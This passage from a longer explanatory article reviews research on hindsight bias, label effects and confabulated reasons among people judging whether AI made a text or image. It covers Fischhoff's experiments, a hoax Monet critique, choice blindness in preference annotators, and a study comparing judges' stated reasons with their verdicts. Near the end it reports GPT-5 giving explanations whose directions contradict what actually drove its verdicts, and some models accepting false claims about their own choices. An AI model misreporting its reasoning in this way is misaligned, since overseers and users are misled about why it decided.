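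The outcome students read also changed which facts they thought were important. One sentence in the account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated its relevance to the outcome on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.8, compared with 4.1 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 from those who had read no outcome. A judge who learns that a machine wrote a passage may likewise find its repetitions more telling than they first seemed.

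These results do not yet prove that anyone made a mistake. The fact that an event happened is some evidence that it was likely, and Fischhoff conceded that people might reasonably raise their estimates for this reason. To address this objection, he ran a second experiment in which he gave 80 students the accounts with outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They should have given the same estimates as students who had read no outcome, even if the outcome was evidence of how likely it had been. Their estimates for the outcomes they had read were still 9.2 points higher on average, so the instruction to ignore the outcome made little difference.

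In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome overestimated how likely the others had thought it, guessing 8.7 points higher on average than those who did not know it. The students who knew the outcome also gave more reasons for their answers. Having many reasons after learning the outcome is therefore poor evidence of having had them before, even without confabulation.

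### Measuring the bias by recall

Fischhoff's experiments compared groups. The other standard method is to question the same people twice, and Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth used it when US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

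An invented example shows how to score this. A judge reads the passage about Patrik's mushrooms and puts the chance that a machine wrote it at 40%, which makes the verdict "human". The experimenter then reveals that a machine wrote it. A week later, the judge recalls having said 65%. The memory has moved 25 points towards the truth, out of a possible 60. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* uses a formula from 1988 that expresses this as a percentage:

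100 × (original − recalled) / (original − correct) = 100 × (40 − 65) / (40 − 100) ≈ 42%.

A score of 0% means perfect recall, and 100% means the judge remembers having been certain of the right answer. A negative score means the judge's memory moved away from that answer.

The shift also changes what the judge would conclude about their own skill, because they remember a wrong verdict as a right one. The Brier score for this trial was 0.36, but it improves to 0.12 if calculated from the remembered estimate. Someone looking back over a year of such trials could sincerely believe they had been accurate and well calibrated. Likewise, many of the events that Fischhoff and Beyth's participants had called very unlikely did happen, but the participants remembered giving low probabilities to almost none of the events they believed had happened.

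Some of the 25-point shift may come from ordinary forgetting rather than hindsight bias. People who forget a number often guess near the middle of the scale, so someone who had said 40% might guess 50%, which would look like a shift towards the truth. Researchers can correct for this by also testing recall for items whose answers they never revealed. If judges who said 40% about those items recall 47% on average, forgetting explains about 7 points of the shift and hindsight bias about 18.

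Knowing the answer can make it harder for people to remember their original estimate, and it can distort the guess they make when they cannot remember it. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (2019) pooled nine studies to separate these effects. Learning the answer made remembering harder about equally for younger and older adults, but it was more likely to distort older adults' guesses.

Comparing separate groups avoids the problem of forgetting because nobody has to remember an earlier estimate. Suppose that readers who don't know the answer put the chance that a machine wrote a passage at 40% on average. If other readers learn that a machine wrote it, try to answer as though they didn't know, and average 52%, the bias is 12 percentage points. But we can't tell which of those readers were biased, since none of them gave an estimate before learning the answer.

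Using knowledge of an outcome to judge an event can also affect later judgments. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged events both when told to use what they knew of the outcome and when told to ignore it. Two weeks later, they were all told to ignore it. Those whose earlier session had ended with the instruction to use their knowledge gave the true outcome a 63% chance, compared with 54% for those whose session had ended with the instruction to ignore it.

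### How large and how reliable the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. (Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection.) The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. With a d of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of the people who don't know it would.

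Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues compared these with real-world events and case histories. Like an almanac question, "Did a machine write this?" has a definite answer that someone can look up, which is a weak reason to expect a larger effect. Guilbault and colleagues also found that experiments that tried to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one remedy, having people think of other explanations for the outcome.

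No meta-analysis of the whole field seems to have appeared since 2004, and recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment in a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), may not be independent evidence. Pinto's study and Seda's both examined depressive symptoms as well, and their summaries report the main result in nearly the same words, which suggests that they used the same participants.

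Hindsight bias is therefore well supported overall, but its size varies widely, so the 2004 average may not hold for a new task such as judging AI output.

### Errors that look like hindsight bias

Suppose a teacher is 60% sure that a machine wrote an essay and accuses the student, who confesses. Another teacher, equally sure on equally good evidence, accuses a student who then produces a full set of handwritten drafts. Colleagues who call the first accusation sound and the second reckless show outcome bias, which is rating a decision by how it turned out. They can do this even while accepting that both teachers had good reason to be 60% sure. If they also say that the signs of machine writing were much clearer in the first essay, they show hindsight bias. Hugh and Dekker make the same distinction in a review of how people judge medical negligence, where a reviewer who knows that the patient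 was harmed can make both errors.

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have ignoring what they know when they estimate what a less informed person knows or would notice. It can occur without an event, a revealed outcome or an earlier estimate. For example, a researcher who has made a set of fake photographs may expect participants to spot far more of them than they do. Fischhoff's third experiment measured something very similar by having students guess how less informed students had answered. Their guesses resembled the answers of students who had tried to ignore the outcome, and Fischhoff inferred that people answer for others by imagining what they would have said in the same position. The curse of knowledge may therefore share a cause with hindsight bias, which affects how people judge their own earlier views.

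A label effect is a change in how people perceive or rate an item caused by learning who or what made it. A person who likes a painting less after hearing that it came from an image generator shows a label effect, even if they remember correctly how much they liked it before. They show hindsight bias only if they claim they never liked it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning it was AI-generated. The experiment shows that the reveal changed people's opinion of the image, but not whether it changed their memory of their earlier opinion.

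Genuine learning is the hardest thing to distinguish from hindsight bias. A judge who learns that GPT-4o wrote the mushroom passage, and then looks for repeated sentence openings in the next text, is making sensible use of the answer. Roese and Vohs say that such knowledge is useful for present and future decisions, but leads to error when people use it to judge what they or others should have known earlier. The Czech participants who improved with feedback were learning in this useful way. They may also have had hindsight bias, but nobody checked by asking them to recall their earlier confidence.

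Hindsight bias and learning can have the same source. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, found that the usual procedure for producing hindsight bias also taught people something they could apply to new items. They also found the bias when people had learned the correct values only for other items of the same kind. A judge who gets better at spotting machine texts through training may therefore find it harder to remember how those texts looked beforehand.

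### The Monet that people took for an AI image

In May 2026, an anonymous artist who uses the name @SHL0MS posted a cropped image of a real Claude Monet painting on the social media site X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*. The painting shows water lilies, dates from about 1915 and hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. The artist claimed to have just generated the image with AI in Monet's style, and asked people to describe in detail "what makes this inferior to a real Monet painting". The post also carried X's "Made with AI" label.

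PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* collected many of the replies. One person found "no cohesion to the depth and color choices" and complained that the reflection of a tree bled into the lily pads. Another wrote that reflections in AI art were just noise, whereas Monet understood how light behaves on water. A third said the picture aroused no emotion. Another person drew lines over it to show that the eye had no sensible path to follow. One critique was more than 700 words long. Many people deleted their replies as the post spread, but other users had already taken screenshots.

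The natural explanation for this episode is a label effect, because the critics saw the false label before they criticized the picture. It isn't a clear example of hindsight bias, since they had made no earlier judgment that they could misremember, and nobody asked them what they would have thought without the label. Their replies also resemble those of the students who found the same sentence about British officers more or less relevant depending on which side they thought had won. The picture does have blurred reflections, but viewers can take them for Monet's style or for a fault, depending on whether they think he or an AI made it.

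Hindsight bias is more likely among the people who laughed at the critics afterwards. They read the replies knowing the painting was real, and may have felt they would have recognised it at once. Someone who calls the critics fools for believing an official-looking label may also be showing outcome bias, since trusting the label would have seemed reasonable if it had been true.

The episode is weak evidence even of a label effect. The critics chose to reply, and people who saw nothing wrong with the picture had little reason to. The person who posted it asked for faults, so a helpful reader would have looked for some, as they might with a painting they knew was genuine. Nobody asked the critics whether the image was AI-generated, so the replies don't measure how well people can detect AI images. Some of the criticisms may be fair, because one can prefer other Monets to this one. The oil painter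 Kendric Tonn, who defended the picture before the truth came out, called it a very credible Monet but not a top-tier one. The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised it from its brushwork as a detail of a late Monet.

We also cannot tell what share of viewers believed the label. Lichtenberg does not explain the figure of 6.7 million in the headline, and it cannot plausibly be the number of people who wrote a critique. A proper test would show the same picture to two randomly chosen groups, labelled as a Monet for one and as AI-generated for the other, and ask each group for its faults and merits.

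### Controlled experiments with labels

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments of this kind with texts. In August 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B rephrased the openings of Wikipedia articles, summarised news stories and wrote persuasive paragraphs. Paid raters then compared each machine text with a human one. Some raters saw no labels and guessed which text a person had written before choosing the better one. Others saw correct labels, and a third group saw swapped labels, with "Human Generated" on the machine text and "AI Generated" on the human one.

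Without labels, raters picked out the human text 50.1% of the time for rephrasing and 49.9% for persuasion, no better than guessing. For summaries they were right 56.9% of the time, which is too far above 50% to be luck with 1,800 answers for each task. Raters could therefore recognise human summaries slightly better than chance, though they tended to prefer the machine ones. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that raters could not tell the texts apart.

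The table shows how often raters preferred the text that a person had really written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Swapping the labels on the same texts changed the preference for the human-written text by 32 to 37 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for texts labelled as human as "over 30%", which is easy to misread. For rephrasing, correct labels raised the preference for the human-written text from 48.8% to 64.8%, a rise of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the original figure.

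We cannot tell from these results whether raters were marking down AI or favouring people, because one text always had the human label and the other the AI label. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, could separate the two because some participants saw no label. They showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Flawed comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. The human label therefore made people more lenient towards bad arguments, while the AI label made almost no difference. Participants were about equally confident under every label, so the effect could not be detected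 from their confidence.

Labels do not always change how people rate the content. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated news, travel, health and joke texts, all written by humans. When the label mentioned AI, they were less satisfied and thought less of the creator's qualifications and effort. But the label did not affect how original, trustworthy or well presented they found the texts. When they compared texts side by side, as Zhu and colleagues' raters did, the label affected their choices only marginally, and only for health texts. It is unclear why the two studies' results differ.

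When people see no label, their beliefs about who made something are also linked to how much they like it. Chen and colleagues analysed a public test in which people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named a favourite. People judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their liking as evidence that a person made it. Experiments in which researchers control the label can show that belief affects liking, but they cannot rule out that liking also affects belief.

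### The missing experiment on AI detection

No published experiment seems to have tested hindsight bias in AI detection directly. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that people overrate their ability because they remember their correct guesses and often don't notice when an image has fooled them. Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023), in *GenAI Mirage*, discuss hindsight bias as a risk for forensic experts. They also propose an "impostor bias", a tendency to suspect that genuine recordings and pictures are AI-generated. This is a response bias and does not depend on knowing the answer.

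The closest evidence comes from *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, in which 399 people rated their confidence before a task and later tried to remember the rating. The ratings they remembered were closer to their actual performance than the ratings they had given, with an effect of 0.36. If the same holds for AI detection, a person who expected to get 80% right and then got 55% would remember expecting less than 80%. But the experiment measured confidence in a whole task, so the result may not carry over to judgments of single texts.

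A direct test could build on Milička and colleagues' experiment. Judges would read 40 short texts, half by people and half by a named current model, and estimate the probability that a machine wrote each one. The software would save their estimates, then reveal the answers for a randomly chosen half of the texts. A week later, the judges would try to recall all 40 estimates. The hindsight bias would be the average shift towards the truth, from saved to recalled estimates, for texts with revealed answers minus the average shift for the others. Subtracting the second average would remove the effect of ordinary forgetting.

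The experimenters should also check whether judges still remember the answers. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people trivia statements from websites with either AI or human authors, without warning them of a memory test. Afterwards, participants had almost no memory of whether a statement had come from an AI or a human author. A judge who has forgotten that a machine wrote a text might show little hindsight bias about it, and averaging such cases with the rest would hide the effect.

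For some texts, the experimenters could follow Fischhoff and reveal a false answer, then correct it at the end. If judges who hear "machine" remember more suspicion than judges who hear "human" about the same text, the difference must come from the answer. Judges would finish with new texts by the same model, to measure how much they had actually learned. To test the curse of knowledge, other participants would see the texts with the answers and estimate how many uninformed readers had got each one right.

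Judges should also rate how foreseeable each answer was, because learning the answer could make it seem either more or less foreseeable. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when people can easily explain an outcome. A judge who learns that a machine wrote the text about Patrik's mushrooms can point to all the sentences beginning "I love". When a machine text has no visible faults, judges have no such explanation and may be surprised instead. The experiment would therefore need both clumsy and convincing machine texts, since using only clumsy ones could make the bias look more general than it is.

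It would also need enough people to detect the effect. For an 80% chance of doing so, a comparison between informed and uninformed readers needs about 105 people in each group if the effect is as large as Guilbault and colleagues' average, and about 1,090 if it is as small as Seda and colleagues' estimate.

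## Whether stated reasons report what moved the judge

Judges of machine output can usually give reasons for a verdict, but those reasons may not describe how they reached it. The people who took a real Monet for an AI image readily explained what was wrong with it. A school that asks a teacher why an essay looks machine-written expects to learn what the teacher noticed, but psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can reliably report how they reached a judgment. In 2026, researchers tested that doubt on people judging AI-written text.

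### True reasons, bad reasons and confabulated ones

Suppose four judges decide that a machine wrote the passage about Patrik's mushrooms. Anna decides this because she notices the run of sentences beginning "I love" and takes it as a sign of machine writing. Her reason is a true report of what moved her, and it is also good evidence if machine texts repeat themselves more than human ones.

Ben decides "machine" because he finds the passage hard to read. His report of his reason is true too, but difficulty is bad evidence of machine writing, since participants in the Czech experiment usually found the machine's text easier to read.

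Clara decides within seconds because the passage reminds her of something a chatbot once wrote to her. When asked why, she looks back at the text, sees the repeated openings, and says they are how she could tell. Her reason is as good as Anna's, but it played no part in her verdict. She is confabulating rather than lying, because she believes what she says.

David says he can just tell, and many interrogators in the 2025 Turing test said the same. Something in the passage influenced his judgment, but he can't say what.

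Ben would judge better if he learned that the sign he relies on indicates the opposite of what he thinks. Correcting Clara's stated reason wouldn't change her verdicts, because they don't depend on it, but someone else could still use her remark about repetition to check a text. In real cases, a verdict can have several causes, and a judge may report only some of them.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

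To check whether a judge's stated reason is true, a researcher needs evidence of what moved the judge besides the judge's word. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) changed one thing in a situation, measured whether people's responses changed, and then asked people what had influenced them.

In a well-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

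In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent". The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students explained that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could still remember them.

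People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version mostly found his looks, accent and mannerisms attractive, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said these features had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed that their dislike had made the features seem worse. A judge who has already decided that a machine wrote a passage could likewise start to find its phrasing flat, and then give the flatness as the reason for the decision.

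Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than remembering their own thinking. If so, outsiders should give much the same reasons as participants. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Outsiders read only a summary of the details and guessed their influence. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with the real effects and with the outsiders' guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

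| Rating | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades ought to count, but outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate reason is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They argued that people give true reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes are plausible. They expected people to feel certain under similar conditions, whether or not the plausible cause had any effect.

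### Objections to those experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments could not show that people are never right about their own thinking.

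Later critics objected that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. The correlations in the table are imprecise because each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. A correlation of 0.14 from five pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.91, which is compatible with both very poor and very good self-knowledge.

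More fundamentally, these experiments measured influence on groups, not individuals. Of every 100 students who learned the word pairs, 20 said "Tide", and about 10 of those would have said it anyway. For those 10, "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason, but nobody can tell which students they were. The stockings experiment is stronger evidence that people misreport their reasons, since the differences they described did not exist. But even there, being on the right may have made a pair look finer. A shopper who said "I chose it because it looked finer" would then have been correct, but would have missed that its position made it look that way.

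Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a more general reply in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that people can report what they were paying attention to for a short time afterwards, while it is still in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, or asks too late or too vaguely, the person has to work out an answer, which may sound the same as a memory.

Ericsson and Simon pointed to tasks in which people's reports were extremely accurate. In one, participants stated the rule they were following before they sorted each card, and they broke their stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Because they gave the reason before they acted, they could not have made it up afterwards to fit. Ericsson and Simon also showed how much people's reports depend on the question they are asked. Early experiments had found that people learned lists of word pairs faster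 when earlier lists supplied a link between the words, yet seemed unaware of using the links. When later experimenters took people through the list item by item and asked what came to mind, most reported at least one link.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people asked afterwards about their motives had been no better than outsiders at identifying what moved them. They also described a boy who had learned to predict, from patterns on a display, whether he would win a game. When asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he did not know, and when the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

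A judge of machine output may resemble the card sorters or the boy, depending on how the judge works. Someone who counts typing errors is attending to them and can say so. But if someone reads a passage and judges it by feeling, they have no such count to report, and an experimenter who insists on a reason may get a guess.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme had yet grown out of this work. They had developed a method the year before to fill the gap. With it they could detect when an individual was confabulating, which group comparisons could not do.

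In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. The experimenter then slid the chosen picture across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

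Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes everyone who later claimed to have noticed something and could pick out a swapped picture. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

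Most participants went on to explain why they had preferred the face in their hand. Some explanations could not have been true, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose the woman in the picture for her dark hair. Others clearly referred to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the picture was solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices.

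Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. They raised the possibility that people confabulate about their ordinary choices too, since the two kinds of explanation are so alike. But because of the swap, any reason participants gave for choosing the face before them had to be false, so the experiment can't show how often people's reasons are false when nobody has tricked them. It does show that a explanation can be detailed and confident without being true. A head teacher listening to a colleague explain how they knew an essay was machine-written therefore can't tell from the manner of the explanation whether it is true.

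### Asking more carefully

If the trouble lies partly in how people are questioned, a better interview might help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with one change. For two of the three swapped pairs, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the remaining pair, the experimenter handed the picture back face down and guided the participant in describing the choice.

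The interviewer tried to keep the participant on the moment of choosing, asking what they had seen, heard and felt, and steering them away from general remarks and justifications. Interviewers of this kind also watch for signs that someone is reliving an experience, such as slower speech, concrete words and a drifting gaze. After this interview, participants detected the swap 80% of the time. Without it, they did about as badly as people in the original study, who detected only about 20% of swaps, not counting trials that followed a first detection.

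The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. The interview gave participants more time to recall the face they had chosen, and it began before they could see the wrong one. Describing a face aloud for several minutes might have made the swap obvious even if participants had no special access to their own thinking. Detecting a swap also shows only that people remember which face they chose, and they could remember that perfectly while being wrong about why they chose it.

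Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, and claim only that people can become aware with expert help. Judges of machine output seldom get such help. They normally type a sentence or two into a box, which is much closer to the conditions under which people failed to notice the swaps.

### Choice blindness in people who rate AI answers

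Companies train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators read two answers from a model and pick the better one, and the company uses many such choices to adjust the model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice a swap.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public collection that Anthropic released in 2022. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with only the answer they had selected and were asked to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

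One participant was given two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about how bright the object is in the sky.

It would be easy to read the 91% as a rate of confabulation, but Wu's sorting of the explanations gives a different picture.

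| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Content of the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the swapped answer | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only the explanations that drew on the swapped answer, about a fifth of the total, are clear cases of confabulation. A larger group described the answer the participant had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Wu treats this as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that these participants already had a reason in mind and typed it without reading the page closely. Remarks such as "Good response. I like it" can't be checked because they fit any answer.

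Some people notice a swap but don't object. Nine participants said nothing during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu cites a 2025 study of pupil size which suggests that some people in such experiments register the swap without reporting it. Wu considers this unimportant for training AI, because a company receives the same label whether or not the annotator had doubts. It matters more for confabulation, because a person who notices a mistake and politely plays along is not giving a sincere explanation.

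Another reason for caution is that language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checking. Real annotators often see both answers throughout and don't have to write explanations, so they might notice more swaps or fewer. Nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary annotation work. A person could also have a firm and sensible preference for one answer and still not notice, a page later, that a website had displayed the other.

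### Comparing reasons with verdicts, step by step

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested the reasons people give when they judge who or what made something, which neither the annotators nor the people choosing faces had to do. They recruited 3,824 people, and each made a single judgment.

Participants read a short story involving something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding. They then read two answers to a question about what a character was thinking, one written by a person and the other by an OpenAI model. The model was GPT-4 for 1,904 participants and GPT-5 for the other 1,920. The researchers used only correct answers, so participants couldn't identify the AI by errors about the story. Some participants were asked to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. They then rated their confidence and described how they had decided, including anything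 that had stood out as human or AI-like.

Zhao and colleagues first worked out which features separated human answers from AI answers. They measured 12 features of every answer, including its length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy, level of detail and tone. For each pair, they calculated how much the human answer differed from the AI answer on each feature, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these differences which answer was the human one. It was right for 98% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. The regression gives each feature a weight, which is positive if more of the feature points to a human and negative if more of it points to a machine. GPT-4's answers were longer and more redundant than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

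A second regression used the same differences to predict people's verdicts instead of the truth. Its weights show which features went with a verdict of "human" or "AI", regardless of what participants said about those features. If people tended to call the longer answer the AI's, length gets a negative weight in this regression even when it doesn't predict the truth. Roughly this happened with GPT-5, where people kept relying on length after it had stopped being useful.

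The third step turned the explanations into weights as well. GPT-4o read each explanation and recorded which of the 12 features it mentioned, and whether the writer took more of each one as a sign of a human or of a machine. Two researchers also coded 379 of the explanations, and their codes closely matched GPT-4o's. Averaging the codes gave one set of weights for each group of participants.

The researchers could now compare what people said with what they did. If *v* stands for the weights that predict verdicts and *e* for the weights from the explanations, then

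alignment = Σ*v*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (√Σ*v*ᵢ² × √Σ*e*ᵢ²).

Alignment is 1 if people name the features that predict their verdicts and describe their direction correctly, and −1 if they get every direction backwards. Overlap uses the same formula but drops all the minus signs first, so it measures only whether people name the right features.

Suppose that only two features affect people's judgments. Typing errors push people towards "human" with a weight of 3, and length pushes them towards "AI" with a weight of −4. In their explanations, people give typing errors a weight of 4 and length a weight of 3, implying that length pushed them towards "human". The overlap is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 because they named the right features. The alignment is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 because they got the direction of length wrong.

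### How far people's explanations matched their verdicts

The table gives results for people and for the two models, which Zhao and colleagues also used as judges. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the pairs containing GPT-4's answers, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 judged those containing GPT-5's. Overlap and alignment compare each judge's explanations with that judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Machine answers from | Task | d′ | Overlap | Alignment |
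|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Pick the AI | 1.36 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| People | GPT-4 | Pick the human | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| People | GPT-5 | Pick the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 (chance) | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| People | GPT-5 | Pick the human | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Pick the AI | 0.79 | 0.46 (chance) | 0.10 (chance) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Pick the human | −1.11 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
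| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Pick the AI | 2.09 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Pick the human | 2.01 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

People's alignment is given as a range in both tasks because we know only that it was higher than GPT-5's and can't exceed overlap. The d′ values aren't comparable with those from other experiments. The researchers calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight judgments and then averaged the results. With the usual correction for empty cells, this method can't produce a value above about 2.6.

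When the machine answers came from GPT-4, people's explanations matched their verdicts fairly well. People tended to name the features that predicted their choices, and they mostly described the direction of their effect correctly. If the stated reasons had no connection to what moved people, both rates would have been close to chance, so the claim that all stated reasons are confabulated is too strong.

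People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify, and their explanations also matched their verdicts less closely. Among people who had to pick the AI answer, the features they named overlapped with the features that predicted their verdicts no more than expected by chance. The overlap was greater than chance among people who had to pick the human answer, but they were worse at identifying GPT-5's answers.

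The chance result is weaker evidence of confabulation than it seems, because of how the researchers defined chance. Any two sets of weights overlap somewhat when their signs are ignored, so Zhao and colleagues shuffled the features thousands of times and used the average overlap as their baseline. This works well if verdicts depend mainly on one or two features. But if verdicts depended equally on all 12, shuffling would make no difference, and even perfectly truthful explanations would score no better than chance. People's verdicts on GPT-5's answers did depend weakly on many features, which makes truthful explanations harder to distinguish from chance.

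Other parts of the design could also have made people look more self-aware than they were. The researchers took their list of 12 features from the judges' explanations. If something that nobody mentioned had affected the verdicts, as position did with the stockings, it would not be on the list and could not lower the overlap. The study also lacked the kind of outsider group that Nisbett and Wilson called for. Many people believe that chatbots write at length, so someone who had never seen the answers might have guessed that length would affect the verdicts.

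That last point counts more against introspection than against the reasons. If a participant believes that chatbots are wordy and picks the longer answer as the machine's for that reason, then "it was longer" is a true explanation, even if an outsider could have guessed it. For a school or an employer that wants to know what moved a judge, it makes little difference whether the judge looked inward or recited a rule they had actually followed.

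### An accurate judge with unreliable explanations

GPT-5 judged far more accurately than people did, but its explanations matched its verdicts less well than theirs did. It named relevant features more often than chance, but often got their direction wrong. For example, it said that greater detail, easier reading and a more analytical tone had suggested a machine, although it had treated all three as signs of a human when judging. Zhao and colleagues argue that its explanations were not wholly invented, since both overlap and alignment were above chance. But anyone who learned to spot AI text from these explanations would learn several rules that are the opposite of what GPT-5 did.

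Wu found a related weakness when testing 15 language models as replacements for human annotators. Each model chose between two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, but the reasons they had written for their choice were still in the transcript. When Wu had the models give only their choice at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the claim much more often. Six models kept correcting it almost every time. Some of the apparent self-knowledge had therefore come from rereading the transcript, which is a sound way to check what a model decided but doesn't show why it decided that.

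### From the group to a single judge

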